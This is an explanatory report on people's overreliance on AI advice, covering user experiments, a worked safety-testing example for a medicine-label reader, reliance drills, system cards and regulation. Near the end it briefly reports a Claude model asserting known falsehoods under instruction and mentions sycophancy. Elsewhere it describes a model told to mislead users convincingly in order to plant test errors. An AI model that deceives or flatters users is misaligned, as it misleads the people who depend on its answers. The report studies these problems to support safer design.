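Designers add explanations to help users notice when an answer rests on bad reasons. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this on people who either judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants. Everyone who had its help saw its recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words that most influenced the recommendation.

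When people saw the AI's confidence but no explanation, they judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, which was better than the AI alone (84%) or people alone (82%). When they also saw an explanation of the AI's choice, they judged 88% correctly. Explanations brought no significant gain on the other two tasks either, even when a person had written them. They tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Showing the case for the second-best answer when the AI's confidence was low made people agree less often with those recommendations, but did not significantly improve their accuracy.

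In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggest that such explanations fail because checking them takes about as much effort as doing the task. They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time, and for some participants it also highlighted the path to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

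The highlighted path reduced overreliance only on large mazes, which are tedious to solve but no harder than small or medium ones to check for a crossed wall. Written directions ("left, up, right...") were no better than no explanation, presumably because following them was nearly as tedious as solving the maze. Nobody accepted a wrong exit when the path turned blue after crossing a wall, though only 15 people saw this version. People also overrelied less when a correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

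These results are compatible with those of Bansal and colleagues. Under the checking rule, the highlighted path makes a check easier and more likely to catch an error. It also comes close to settling the question, since a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right. Highlighted words in a beer review don't prove that the review is positive, because a negative review can also contain the word "delicious".

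Vasconcelos and colleagues focused on wrong advice, but an additional analysis found that highlights raised overall accuracy on the large mazes, so the gains must have outweighed any losses from rejecting right advice. A more serious limitation is that every wrong path visibly crossed a wall, whereas a chatbot's explanation of a wrong answer may have no visible fault. Explanations may work better when they point to something the user can inspect. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI answering questions together, found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

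Giving people the evidence may matter more than explaining it. In Warren and colleagues' *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 people saw an AI's verdicts, half of them wrong, on eight factual claims, and could open two documents of evidence for each. They chose between using the verdict and doing more research. They used right verdicts 73% of the time and wrong ones 36% of the time, a much larger difference than in most experiments. Written explanations did not significantly change these choices or people's confidence or trust, but people who got one were less likely to open all the evidence (55% and 57% with the two kinds of explanation tested, against 83% without one). So explanations may have saved some reading without measurably worsening people's choices, although a trial of this size could have missed a small effect.

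Explanations can raise people's confidence while barely improving their accuracy. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a small study in which 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. With GPT-4's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5, while their accuracy went from 61% to 63%. Confidence may have been steadier among Warren and colleagues' participants because they had evidence to base it on.

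### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing makes it harder to accept advice without thinking, rather than making the advice easier to check. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three versions on people who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a pictured meal and choose a replacement. In one version, they had to click to see the AI's suggestion. In another, they answered first and could then revise. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. The AI was simulated and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

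When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion and explanation straight away followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people in the forcing versions. The share who found the right ingredient in these cases rose from 8% to 27% with forcing, but this was still well below the 49% for people without any AI.

Across all the meals, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. These figures imply that forcing lowered acceptance of right advice from about 72% to 67%. Right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, so this modest fall cancelled most of the gain on meals where the advice was wrong.

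In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people rated the forcing designs as more complex on average, but their trust in the AI and their wish to use it frequently were not significantly lower. People did better against wrong advice in the versions they trusted and liked less, and researchers often cite the experiment as evidence that people dislike the designs that help them most. That result is a correlation, though, and someone who catches an AI making mistakes has good reason to trust it less.

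The dislike was clearer among people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. They trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less, but also benefited more from them. When the advice was wrong, the share of meals for which they got both the ingredient and its replacement right rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. A designer who relied on satisfaction ratings might therefore remove the delay because the people it helped disliked it.

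### Disclaimers, highlights and withheld answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three changes to answers from GPT-4o. One added a disclaimer reminding people to verify the information. Another highlighted words to which the model had assigned a low probability, using strong red for those below about 37%. The third gave only the reasoning, so people had to work out the answer themselves. Each of the 400 participants answered two law-school admission questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then with advice. Answering first is itself a form of cognitive forcing, so the three changes were tested on people who had already been made to think about each question.

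On the law-school questions, people who disagreed with ordinary advice switched to it 66% of the time when it was right and 56% when it was wrong. With highlighting, these figures fell to 52% and 38%. With the answer withheld, they fell to 58% and 37%. Only the falls for wrong advice were statistically significant, but the estimates suggest that people also followed good advice less often. On the bean jars, withholding the answer clearly lowered both the share of people who moved towards good advice, from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved towards bad advice, from 85% to 57%. People also took considerably longer when the answer was withheld.

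The disclaimer did best on the law-school questions, where people accepted right advice slightly more often (71%) and wrong advice less often (44%). This is surprising because the same sentence appeared under every answer, so it couldn't help anyone identify the wrong ones. Perhaps it made people read the arguments more critically, but they spent little extra time on them. The result needs repeating before anyone relies on it, because there were only two law-school questions, the improvement in telling right advice from wrong was only just statistically significant, and it did not recur with the bean jars.

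Highlighting doesn't show people whether a low probability reflects doubt about a fact or only that the model might have phrased a sentence differently, though it seems better suited to the task because it singles out particular words. Participants who saw highlights rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful. On the law-school questions, their confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they decided correctly. Other kinds of highlighting may work better. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites a laboratory study in which highlighting based on confidence helped users catch errors.

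A confidence score for the whole answer is easier to interpret, and Steyvers and colleagues' simulation of matched wording suggests that it could help readers recognise doubtful answers. But this may not change what they do. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites research in which confidence scores calibrated people's trust without improving their decisions, because people couldn't distinguish right from wrong answers that had the same score. A score may also leave the user's best choice unchanged. If she would be right half the time on her own, she should accept an answer whether it is marked 70% or 95%. The score helps her only if it falls below 50% or she has time to look for a better source.

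### Sources and contradictions

Links give users a better source to consult. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 308 Americans difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each person saw chatbot answers, half of them wrong, with or without an explanation and with or without three links.

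| Chatbot's answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| With explanation | 78% | 83% |
| With links | 73% | 68% |
| With explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people accept more answers of both kinds. Links made them accept fewer wrong answers and, if anything, more right ones. The rise for right answers was not significant by itself, but the difference between the two effects was. (People accepted more wrong answers than right ones without any help because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

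The best version depends on how accurate the chatbot is. When half the answers were wrong, people did best with links alone and were right 53% of the time, compared with 52% when they also had an explanation. If people responded the same way to a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would be right 69% of the time with links alone and 74% with links and an explanation. With links alone, people accept the fewest wrong answers but also use fewer of the correct ones, and that loss matters more when most answers are correct.

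Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link. When people did click, they still accepted 63% of wrong answers, compared with 76% when they had links but didn't click. Those who clicked may have been more careful anyway. The links in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, whereas Oumi could not confirm many of Google's AI Overviews from the pages they linked to.

Some wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One contained the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with such contradictions and 83% of those with consistent explanations. The contradictions arose by chance in three of the twelve wrong explanations, so other differences between the questions may have contributed to the gap. Still, most people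 accepted an answer that they could have refuted with the numbers in front of them. Kim and colleagues suggest detecting contradictions automatically and highlighting them. This would make the error much easier to find, but it can't help when the explanation for a wrong answer is consistent.

### Conversational style and verification buttons

A chatbot's conversational style can partly offset the benefits of these designs. McVerry's *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (2026) describes an experiment by Liao and Sundar in which 477 people tried what they believed was a new AI health assistant. The assistant gave them false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy. People found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

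Some participants also saw a small warning icon, an optional verification button, or a button they had to press before continuing. The buttons let them check whether evidence supported the answer. The icon alone didn't help, and trust fell only among people who pressed a button. Nearly half of those given the optional button pressed it. They may have been more doubtful to begin with, a problem the compulsory button largely avoids. But every answer was false, so the experiment can't show how verification affects people's response to correct advice. They might accept it more often if the check confirmed it, or less often if pressing a button simply made them suspicious.

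Clarifying questions are another part of conversation that can make people less careful. In Zheng, Zheng and colleagues' *Is That Clear?* (2026), 180 people asked an assistant to help with everyday plans, such as buying and installing a smart lock. For half of them, it first asked two questions about their preferences. These people accepted 76% of the correct plans unchanged, compared with 61% for people who got no questions. But they also accepted 52% of plans that broke a stated requirement, compared with 39%, and spent 55 seconds reviewing each plan instead of 81.

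People were most likely to accept a plan with an error when the error was close to the topic of a question the assistant had asked. For example, the assistant might ask whether someone wanted to install the lock herself and respect her choice, but propose delivery in two weeks when she needed it within one. People accepted 60% of plans with this kind of error and 43% of those with an error on a topic the assistant hadn't asked about. It is reasonable to accept a plan more readily when it fits one's preferences, but that fit is not evidence that the delivery date is right. Zheng and colleagues found no change in general trust, so a trust survey would have missed the effect.

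### Comparing the designs

The table below applies the formula for p, w and r to these trials. The last column gives the accuracy at which each design would improve decisions overall if both kinds of error were equally harmful and people responded the same way at every level of accuracy. The figure for right advice under cognitive forcing is the estimate derived above.

| Design | Task | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Improves decisions if advice is right |
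|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Factual questions | 67% → 78% | 78% → 83% | More than 30% of the time |
| Links | Factual questions | 67% → 73% | 78% → 68% | At any accuracy |
| Disclaimer | Law-school questions | 66% → 71% | 56% → 44% | At any accuracy |
| Highlighting | Law-school questions | 66% → 52% | 56% → 38% | Less than 56% of the time |
| Withheld answer | Law-school questions | 66% → 58% | 56% → 37% | Less than 70% of the time |
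| Cognitive forcing | Meals | 72% → 67% | 64% → 48% | Less than 76% of the time |
| Clarifying questions | Everyday plans | 61% → 76% | 39% → 52% | More than 46% of the time |

These limits are rough, because several of the changes could be due to chance. They also make highlighting and withholding answers look better than they are, since people who reject wrong advice on a hard law-school question often choose another wrong answer. But they show why researchers and product teams can reach opposite conclusions about the same design. With a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, withholding the answer would prevent about two wrong acceptances in every 100 cases and cause about seven wrong rejections. That would be worth doing only if a wrong acceptance did almost four times as much harm as a wrong rejection, which might be true for advice about a medicine but not for a film recommendation.

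These figures come from AI systems of different ages. Bansal and colleagues trained RoBERTa, an older language model, to pick labels, and the meal and maze experiments used a simulated AI. The results on links, disclaimers, highlighting and withheld answers are based on text that GPT-4o wrote in 2024. Zheng and colleagues used GPT-5 to write clarifying questions, so their system is the closest to current products. People may well still react to a link or a delay in the same way, but newer models make fewer mistakes, so it has become more important that users don't reject good advice.

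Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found mixed results. They classify seven as showing a positive influence on appropriate reliance, five a negative one and six no explicit effect. The positive group includes cognitive forcing and second opinions, and the group without an effect includes several kinds of explanation and displays of the AI's uncertainty. The five negative results can't all be counted as designs that backfired, because they include difficult tasks and poor first impressions, which are conditions users face rather than designs meant to help them. One study is also counted twice, as a positive result for cognitive effort and a negative one for task difficulty.

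### Do the gains last?

Most of these trials lasted 10 to 30 minutes, and Bo and colleagues' participants saw the disclaimer four times. Someone who asks a chatbot 20 questions a day would see it 7,300 times a year, and if the chatbot is right 95% of the time, 19 out of 20 of those warnings would appear with a correct answer. Bo and colleagues warn that users may learn to ignore the disclaimer, which is called alarm fatigue, and expect disclaimers to work best for new or occasional users.

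Showing warnings less often might slow this process. The imaginary system got 30 of 100 answers wrong and marked 40 answers as doubtful, 24 of them wrong. A warning on every answer would be justified 30% of the time, while a warning on only the doubtful answers would be justified 60% of the time, giving users more reason to keep paying attention. But six errors would appear without a warning, and users might take its absence as a sign that the answer is safe.

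Delays raise a similar problem. A user who waits 30 seconds for each of 20 answers a day loses ten minutes, and can switch to a product without the delay. Buçinca and colleagues suggest forcing people to think only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. The product then has to predict which answers are doubtful, which depends on how well the model's confidence tracks its accuracy.

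Practice could also make some designs more effective. Bo and colleagues think people might learn to interpret highlighting with training, and participants in the maze experiments had practised with feedback before the researchers measured their reliance. Raees and Papangelis describe the way reliance develops over time as under-explored. Designs that make checking easier seem the most likely to last, because they save users effort with each use, while a warning or a delay takes a little attention or time on every answer. This is only a prediction, and a single session can't test it.

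## How should a system be tested for error tolerance and overreliance?

Developers have to test safeguards in their own products with their own users, rather than rely on published trials alone, because a design that works in one product may fail in another. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, describe two studies that highlighted words to which a model had assigned a low probability. Highlighting more than doubled people's accuracy when they researched cars with a language model, but it didn't significantly help programmers complete code.

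An imaginary app reads medicine labels aloud to blind and low-vision people from a phone photo. Its developer wants to know whether it is safe enough to release, and for which uses. The app's figures below are illustrative, but the calculations would be the same for a real product.

### Users, uses and harmful errors

Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework* suggests that product teams start by asking what mistakes the AI can make, how often it makes them, how hard they are to notice, and what happens when users accept them. Teams also consider which users are most at risk, such as people who know little about AI or are new to the task. Microsoft suggests imagining the news headline if users rely on the product too much, which for the label app might be "Woman in hospital after app misreads dose".

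Microsoft also asks whether users with accessibility needs can review the AI's output. This is the most important question for the label app. A sighted tester could catch a wrong dose by glancing at the box, so a test with sighted volunteers would make the app look much safer than it is.

The developer then sets a limit for each harmful error, ideally with the help of pharmacists and blind users.

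| Use | Harmful error | Another way to check | Undetected errors allowed per 10,000 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the dose | "Take one" becomes "take four" | Pharmacist, memory of an earlier prescription | 1 |
| Telling two boxes apart | The name of the wrong medicine | Barcode, shape of the box | 1 |
| Reading warnings | No mention of a warning about alcohol | Pharmacist | 5 |
| Reading the expiry date | The wrong year | Often none | 20 |

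The limit for doses is based on the assumptions that the same people would take a wrong dose about once in 10,000 times without the app, and that the app should do no worse. If 10,000 people each ask for a dose once a day, this limit allows 365 wrong doses a year. If one wrong dose in 100 does serious harm, that means three or four serious injuries a year.

### Measuring errors and acceptance separately

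The rate of undetected errors is the app's error rate multiplied by the share of its errors that users accept. The developer can measure the error rate without users present by running the app on photos of labels whose text is already known. Blind people should take these photos, because a sighted employee's photos would probably be sharper and better framed. If the app gets the dose wrong in 30 of 30,000 photos, its measured error rate is 10 in 10,000, and the true rate is probably between 7 and 14 in 10,000.

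Some uses need no further test. If the app also gets 10 in 10,000 expiry dates wrong, it stays below the limit of 20 even if users accept every error. The limit for doses is lower than the error rate, so the developer needs to know how many wrong doses users would catch.

To find out, the developer runs a trial in which participants handle dummy packs, say how many tablets they would take, and rate how sure they are. One group uses whatever they normally would, such as a magnifier or a call to the pharmacist. A second group uses the app. A third uses the app with a safeguard that asks for a second photo and reads out both doses if they differ. Suppose the two groups with the app produce these results:

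| | App | App with second photo |
|---|---|---|
| Right doses accepted | 97% | 95% |
| Wrong doses accepted | 60% | 20% |
| Average confidence in accepted wrong doses | 90% | 85% |
| Average time per label | 15 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Undetected wrong doses per 10,000 readings | 6 | 2 |

The last row combines the acceptance rates with the error rate from the photos. Per 10,000 readings, the second photo prevents four wrong doses, but it also leads users to reject 200 more right doses and takes them about 56 hours longer. Each rejection might mean a call to the pharmacist, so preventing one wrong dose takes about 14 hours and up to 50 calls. Many users would probably accept this for a strong heart medicine but not for vitamins.

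Both versions still exceed the limit of one. The developer could make the app decline to read blurred photos. If this halved the number of wrong doses and users accepted the same share of those that remained, the version with the second photo would just meet the limit. Otherwise, the developer could release the app for expiry dates and have it refer questions about doses to a pharmacist.

The confidence ratings help explain why people accept errors. Participants who are 90% sure of a wrong dose evidently believe it. Those who accept it when they are only 40% sure might have nobody to ask, and a button that calls a pharmacist could help them more than another photo.

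Passi and colleagues suggest a simpler practical criterion: a person and an AI together should do better than either alone. Users of the basic app would fail it if all errors counted equally, because they reject 300 correct doses for every four wrong ones they catch. But rejecting a correct dose may lead only to a phone call, so the comparison should give more weight to errors that do more harm.

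### How many errors does a test need?

A trial that relies on naturally occurring errors needs many readings. Suppose the app makes an error, usually a harmless one, in 2% of readings. A trial with 1,000 readings would yield an average of only 20 wrong outputs, including one wrong dose. If users accepted 12 of the 20, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Estimating it to within five percentage points would take about 370 wrong outputs, or 18,500 readings.

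Comparing two designs takes an even larger sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 50% in how often users accept wrong output, the developer needs about 385 wrong outputs in each group. At an error rate of 2%, getting that many takes more than 19,000 readings per group.

A result of zero can also be misleading. If nobody accepts a wrong dose in 300 exposures, the rule Lijo applies to error-free audits gives the developer 95% confidence only that the acceptance rate is below 1%. Even if the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no acceptances in 300 exposures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

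The 300 exposures have to be to wrong doses. The app would most likely get every dose right in 300 ordinary readings, so a clean record would provide almost no evidence of how users respond to a wrong one. The exposures also have to be roughly independent. If 30 people each hear ten wrong doses, and responses from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the 300 exposures provide about as much information as 107 independent ones. The upper limit then rises from 1% to nearly 3%.

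The group without the app raises a similar problem. If they make no mistakes in 300 tasks, their error rate is probably below 1%, but the developer needs to know whether it is nearer one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. No trial of a reasonable size can show that. The developer would have to estimate the rate from health records, which leave out unreported mistakes.

### Adding errors without putting users on guard

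The developer could get its 385 wrong outputs from 770 readings by planting errors in half of them, but this would make the app look safer than it is. People who hear a wrong dose every other time will soon stop believing the app, and they will catch errors they would miss at home.

Other features of an experiment can bias the result in either direction. Liu and colleagues, who also planted errors, warned participants that they might lose some of their payment if they didn't take the work seriously, which could have made them more careful than usual. But they also made the task hard enough that participants would need the chatbot's help to finish on time, which could have made them less careful.

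The developer can keep errors rare by giving each person only one. If 300 people each listen to 50 readings, one of them wrong, the error rate is a realistic 2% and the 300 exposures to an error come from different people. This takes 15,000 readings. An option that needs fewer is to assign people at random to groups with error rates of, say, 2%, 10% and 50%. If people accept wrong doses about equally often in each group, the developer can use the higher rates in later tests. If acceptance falls steeply as errors become more common, only the results at 2% are a good guide to everyday use.

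The planted errors should also resemble real ones. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) produced wrong medical answers for *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* by instructing GPT-4o mini to mislead the user as convincingly as possible. When asked which disorder goes with a particular heart sound, it named a narrowed valve instead of a hole between two chambers of the heart. This method is quick, but a model instructed to mislead may produce more persuasive errors than one that has made a mistake. The label app's developer can use a better source by replaying the 30 wrong doses from its photo test to participants.

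Before the trial, the developer should tell participants that the app can make mistakes, as an honest developer would tell any user. Afterwards, it should explain which readings were wrong and why it planted them.

### Signs of overreliance in the logs

Once the app is on sale, the developer can see from its logs whether people take a second photo, scan the barcode or ask to hear the label again. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that heavy reliance with little checking may be a sign of overreliance. But little checking could also be sensible if the app reads 9,990 doses in 10,000 correctly. The logs don't record checks made elsewhere, such as showing the box to a neighbour.

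Logs are more informative when the developer can tell which readings were wrong. If a user scans the barcode, the app can compare the product's name and strength with what it read from the label. The developer can then check whether users behaved differently when the two disagreed. This method covers only users who scan barcodes, who are probably more careful than most, and it doesn't reveal errors in the dose the pharmacist printed.

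Behaviours that indicate overreliance in other products may not indicate it in the label app. Liu and colleagues used software to find 154 clusters of similar behaviour among their participants. They kept 54 that predicted overreliance well in data they had set aside, and only 18 of those were linked to clearly high or low overreliance. Several of the resulting patterns involve copying and pasting, which people don't do with a medicine label. The app's developer could look for its own indicators by logging what people do during the trial with planted errors, then comparing those who accepted a wrong dose with those who rejected one.

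### Reliance drills

Hunter and colleagues propose testing people at work with "reliance drills", in which an organisation secretly adds mistakes to an AI system's output and sees whether users notice. They compare drills to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff. Before a drill, the organisation chooses the mistakes and assesses the risk. Afterwards, it checks for unintended harm, then helps people who missed the mistakes, starting with a simple warning and moving on to training if necessary.

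Their main example is doctors who use AI to draft emails to patients. In about one email in a thousand, the AI would insert a small but important medical error. If the doctor tried to send that draft, the system would block the email and tell the doctor about the error.

At that rate, drills can assess a hospital but not an individual doctor. A doctor who handles 20 drafts a day would face four or five drills a year. Even a doctor who catches 80% of errors would have a 59% chance of failing at least one of four drills, so a single failure is poor grounds for a reprimand. A hospital with 200 such doctors would get almost 900 results a year, enough for a good estimate of what share of errors its staff catch.

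The rate of planted errors also affects how natural the test is. If the AI already makes a serious error in 2% of emails, planting one more in every thousand will hardly change how carefully doctors read. If it makes one in 10,000, planted errors will outnumber real ones ten to one, and doctors may stay alert mainly because of the drills. This could be good for patients, but the results would not show what would happen if the drills stopped.

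Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that drills can do harm because they deceive people. Staff may become anxious, distrust good output, or switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. Hunter and colleagues recommend explaining the purpose of drills in a debriefing and letting doctors suspend them in urgent situations. Where a false output would always be too dangerous, as in the control of nuclear weapons, they would allow drills only in a separate training environment.

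The label app belongs in that last group. Unlike an email system, which can block a message, the app can't stop someone from swallowing a tablet after it misreads the label. Its developer could post dummy packs to volunteers every few months, although people will probably be less careful with a pack they know is fake. Hunter and colleagues define overreliance as following AI advice on a problem that the user would have solved better alone. A blind person who can't read the label without help may not meet that definition when she fails a drill, but her failure would still show that the app needs a better safeguard.

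Whether drills reduce overreliance is an open question. Hunter and colleagues outline a trial with at least 150 medical students that would compare people working without AI, with AI, and with AI plus one or two drills, but they report no results. The drill group's overall score would matter as much as its overreliance, since a drill might only teach people to reject good advice.

### When the model changes

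A test result applies to one version of a product, and models change so quickly that a three-month user trial could be out of date before it ended. OpenAI published *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, on September 3, then *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on October 7, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on October 26 and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17.

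The label app's developer can test every new version on the same 30,000 photos, because this needs no participants. The developer should repeat the user trial when the errors become rarer or change in kind, or when the app phrases its answers differently. Suppose a new model halves the number of wrong doses, from 10 to 5 per 10,000, mostly because glare causes fewer misreadings. The model makes the remaining errors in both photos, so the safeguard no longer exposes them, and users accept 50% of the wrong doses instead of 20%. Undetected wrong doses then rise from 2 to 2.5 per 10,000, even though the model makes half as many errors. Microsoft's framework likewise warns that rare mistakes may be harder to detect.

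### What developers measure and publish

Microsoft's framework recommends that product teams give users a realistic idea of what the system can do, signal when they should check its output, and make checking easy. It also recommends testing safeguards with users and recording their accuracy, time and satisfaction. *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues, 2025) explains that user research is essential because safeguards can backfire. But the framework gives no tolerable error rate or sample size, so a team could follow every step and still learn very little because it tested its product on only 20 wrong outputs.

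Published safety reports on general models mostly cover how often the model errs, which is the first half of the calculation. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra makes fewer factual errors than its predecessor on conversations in which users had flagged a mistake. These conversations are real, but like incident reports, they leave out the errors that nobody noticed, which matter most for overreliance.

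OpenAI also tested Astra's answers to health questions. On a benchmark for clinicians' use, Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 after an adjustment for length, compared with 60.5 for its predecessor. The benchmark measures only the quality of the answers, so it can't show whether a doctor would have noticed the bad ones.

The card does include a test of "emotional reliance", OpenAI's term for unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, not for accepting wrong answers. Simulated users, rather than real people, hold long conversations with the model, and OpenAI scores whether the replies comply with its policies. The card's sections on health, hallucinations and deception contain no experiment on whether people accept wrong answers.

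Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates much less than Sonnet 4.6 and is much less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter or agree with users. It also found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic card, lists calibration among the properties Anthropic assesses. Such tests can show that a model gives fewer wrong answers or better warnings, but not what users do with them.

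A company that supplies a general model can reasonably leave user testing of a label app to the firm that makes the app. It has a weaker case for doing so with a product it offers to the public itself, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Anthropic does with Claude. Even if these companies can't test every use, some common ones are easy to name, such as questions about medicines. Ibrahim and colleagues concede that there is little evidence on overreliance in practice and partly blame the lack of good measures. For factual questions, though, a useful first test would be fairly cheap. If 400 people each received one wrong answer among many right ones, a system card could report, to within about five percentage points, the share who accepted the wrong answer.

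## Do product standards and product liability law already cover overreliance?

Product standards and liability law partly cover overreliance. Some rules require manufacturers to plan for users who trust a product too much, but most of these rules apply to cars, medical devices and a list of sensitive uses of AI. General-purpose AI assistants mostly fall outside them.

A rule can require that a product work well, that it not injure people, or that its maker plan for foreseeable misuse. A quality rule for the app that reads medicine labels would cover how accurately it reads them. An app that is 99.9% accurate could still fail a safety rule if the remaining errors were wrong doses. A misuse rule would require the developer to consider people who ignore the instructions, for instance by photographing a loose tablet and asking what it is.

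Someone who asks the app for a dose and believes the answer is using it as its developer intended, so her overreliance isn't misuse. If the instructions tell her to confirm every dose with a pharmacist, the same behaviour becomes misuse, but it is still foreseeable because people use the app to avoid calling a pharmacist. Makers of chatbots and driver-assistance systems give similar instructions, so whether a rule covers overreliance depends largely on whether it excludes use that goes against the instructions.

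### Where standards put the user's mistakes

ISO/IEC 25010, the international standard for software quality, lists "user error protection" among the properties of good software. This means protection against mistakes in operating a product, such as asking for confirmation before deleting a file. It does not cover someone who operates a translation app correctly but accepts a wrong translation. The standard treats accuracy under a different heading, so the app could do well on both without anyone checking whether users notice its errors. The 2023 edition added safety as a separate quality.

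ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning unintended use that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. It also ranks the remedies, with safer design first, protective measures such as alarms second, and warnings and training last. By that ranking, a notice that AI can make mistakes is the weakest kind of remedy.

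Under ISO 26262, car engineers rate what could happen after an electronic fault by its severity, by how often the driving situation arises, and by controllability, the driver's chance of averting harm. A fault is "simply controllable" if at least 99% of drivers could avoid harm and "normally controllable" if at least 90% could. For a potentially fatal fault in everyday driving, the required safety level is B if at least 99% of drivers could avoid harm and D, the strictest, if fewer than 90% could.

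The evidence behind a controllability rating can be thin. An annex to the standard accepts a test in which all 20 of 20 drivers cope as support for the 90% class, although that result shows, with 95% confidence, only that at least about 85% of drivers would cope. The ratings also assume that drivers are fit to drive and take due care, so they will be too favourable if the system itself makes drivers less careful.

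ISO 26262 deals with faults, but a language model that invents a court case has no fault in this sense. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's system works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation, as when a camera fails to recognise a lorry in glare. It also covers foreseeable misuse, including a driver who stops paying attention and so can't step in. Of the four standards, ISO 21448 describes overreliance best, but it applies only to road vehicles.

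### Rules written for AI

The EU's AI Act explicitly addresses overreliance. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online copy of the current text, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, and "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the article calls automation bias. These duties cover reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose, so a provider can't escape them by forbidding users to trust the output.

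These EU AI Act requirements don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them from August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) says the delay gives the standards committee time to write down how providers can comply.

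Writing a standard for human oversight is hard because a recruiter can know about automation bias and still not know which of 50 rankings is wrong. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can build a good override button, for example, but it can't give an overworked recruiter more than 30 seconds per application. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says that nobody has clearly defined when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise automation bias. A standard could partly fix this by requiring a trial with planted errors and setting a minimum share that overseers must catch.

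The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers automation bias when deciding which software to regulate. American law exempts some software for health professionals from medical device rules if they can review the basis of each recommendation themselves and don't rely primarily on the recommendation. In its non-binding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA reasons that automation bias increases in urgent situations because people have too little time to consider other information, so software for time-critical decisions can't qualify for the exemption. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules on a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from a few standard measurements, but it does intend to enforce them if the program predicts events in the next 24 hours.

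The exemption depends on what information the developer supplies, not on how often or how well doctors use it. In the dermatology trial, for example, physicians could read CORA's sources but still often gave up a right answer for a wrong one that seemed supported. The FDA says only that developers may "in some cases" need to test usability.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) comes closest to covering chatbots in general. NIST, the US standards institute, lists 12 risks of generative AI. One of them, "Human-AI Configuration", includes both over-reliance and aversion to algorithms, as well as automation bias and emotional entanglement. The document says automation bias can worsen other risks, such as false answers. But it is voluntary, and it sets no limit on how many errors users may accept.

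### Tesla's Autopilot

Autopilot steers a car and controls its speed, but Tesla tells drivers to supervise it constantly. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, of 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died.

In 109 of these frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long before impact an attentive driver would have seen the hazard. Such a driver would have had at least five seconds in 59 of the crashes, including 19 with at least ten. The actual drivers mostly braked in the last second or not at all, although they had passed Tesla's attention checks.

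NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined a permissive Autopilot with a weak system for keeping drivers engaged. Automatic steering switched off when a driver corrected it, which may have discouraged drivers from staying involved in the driving. Rival systems paused during a correction and then resumed. NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver isn't in control, while competitors preferred words like "assist".

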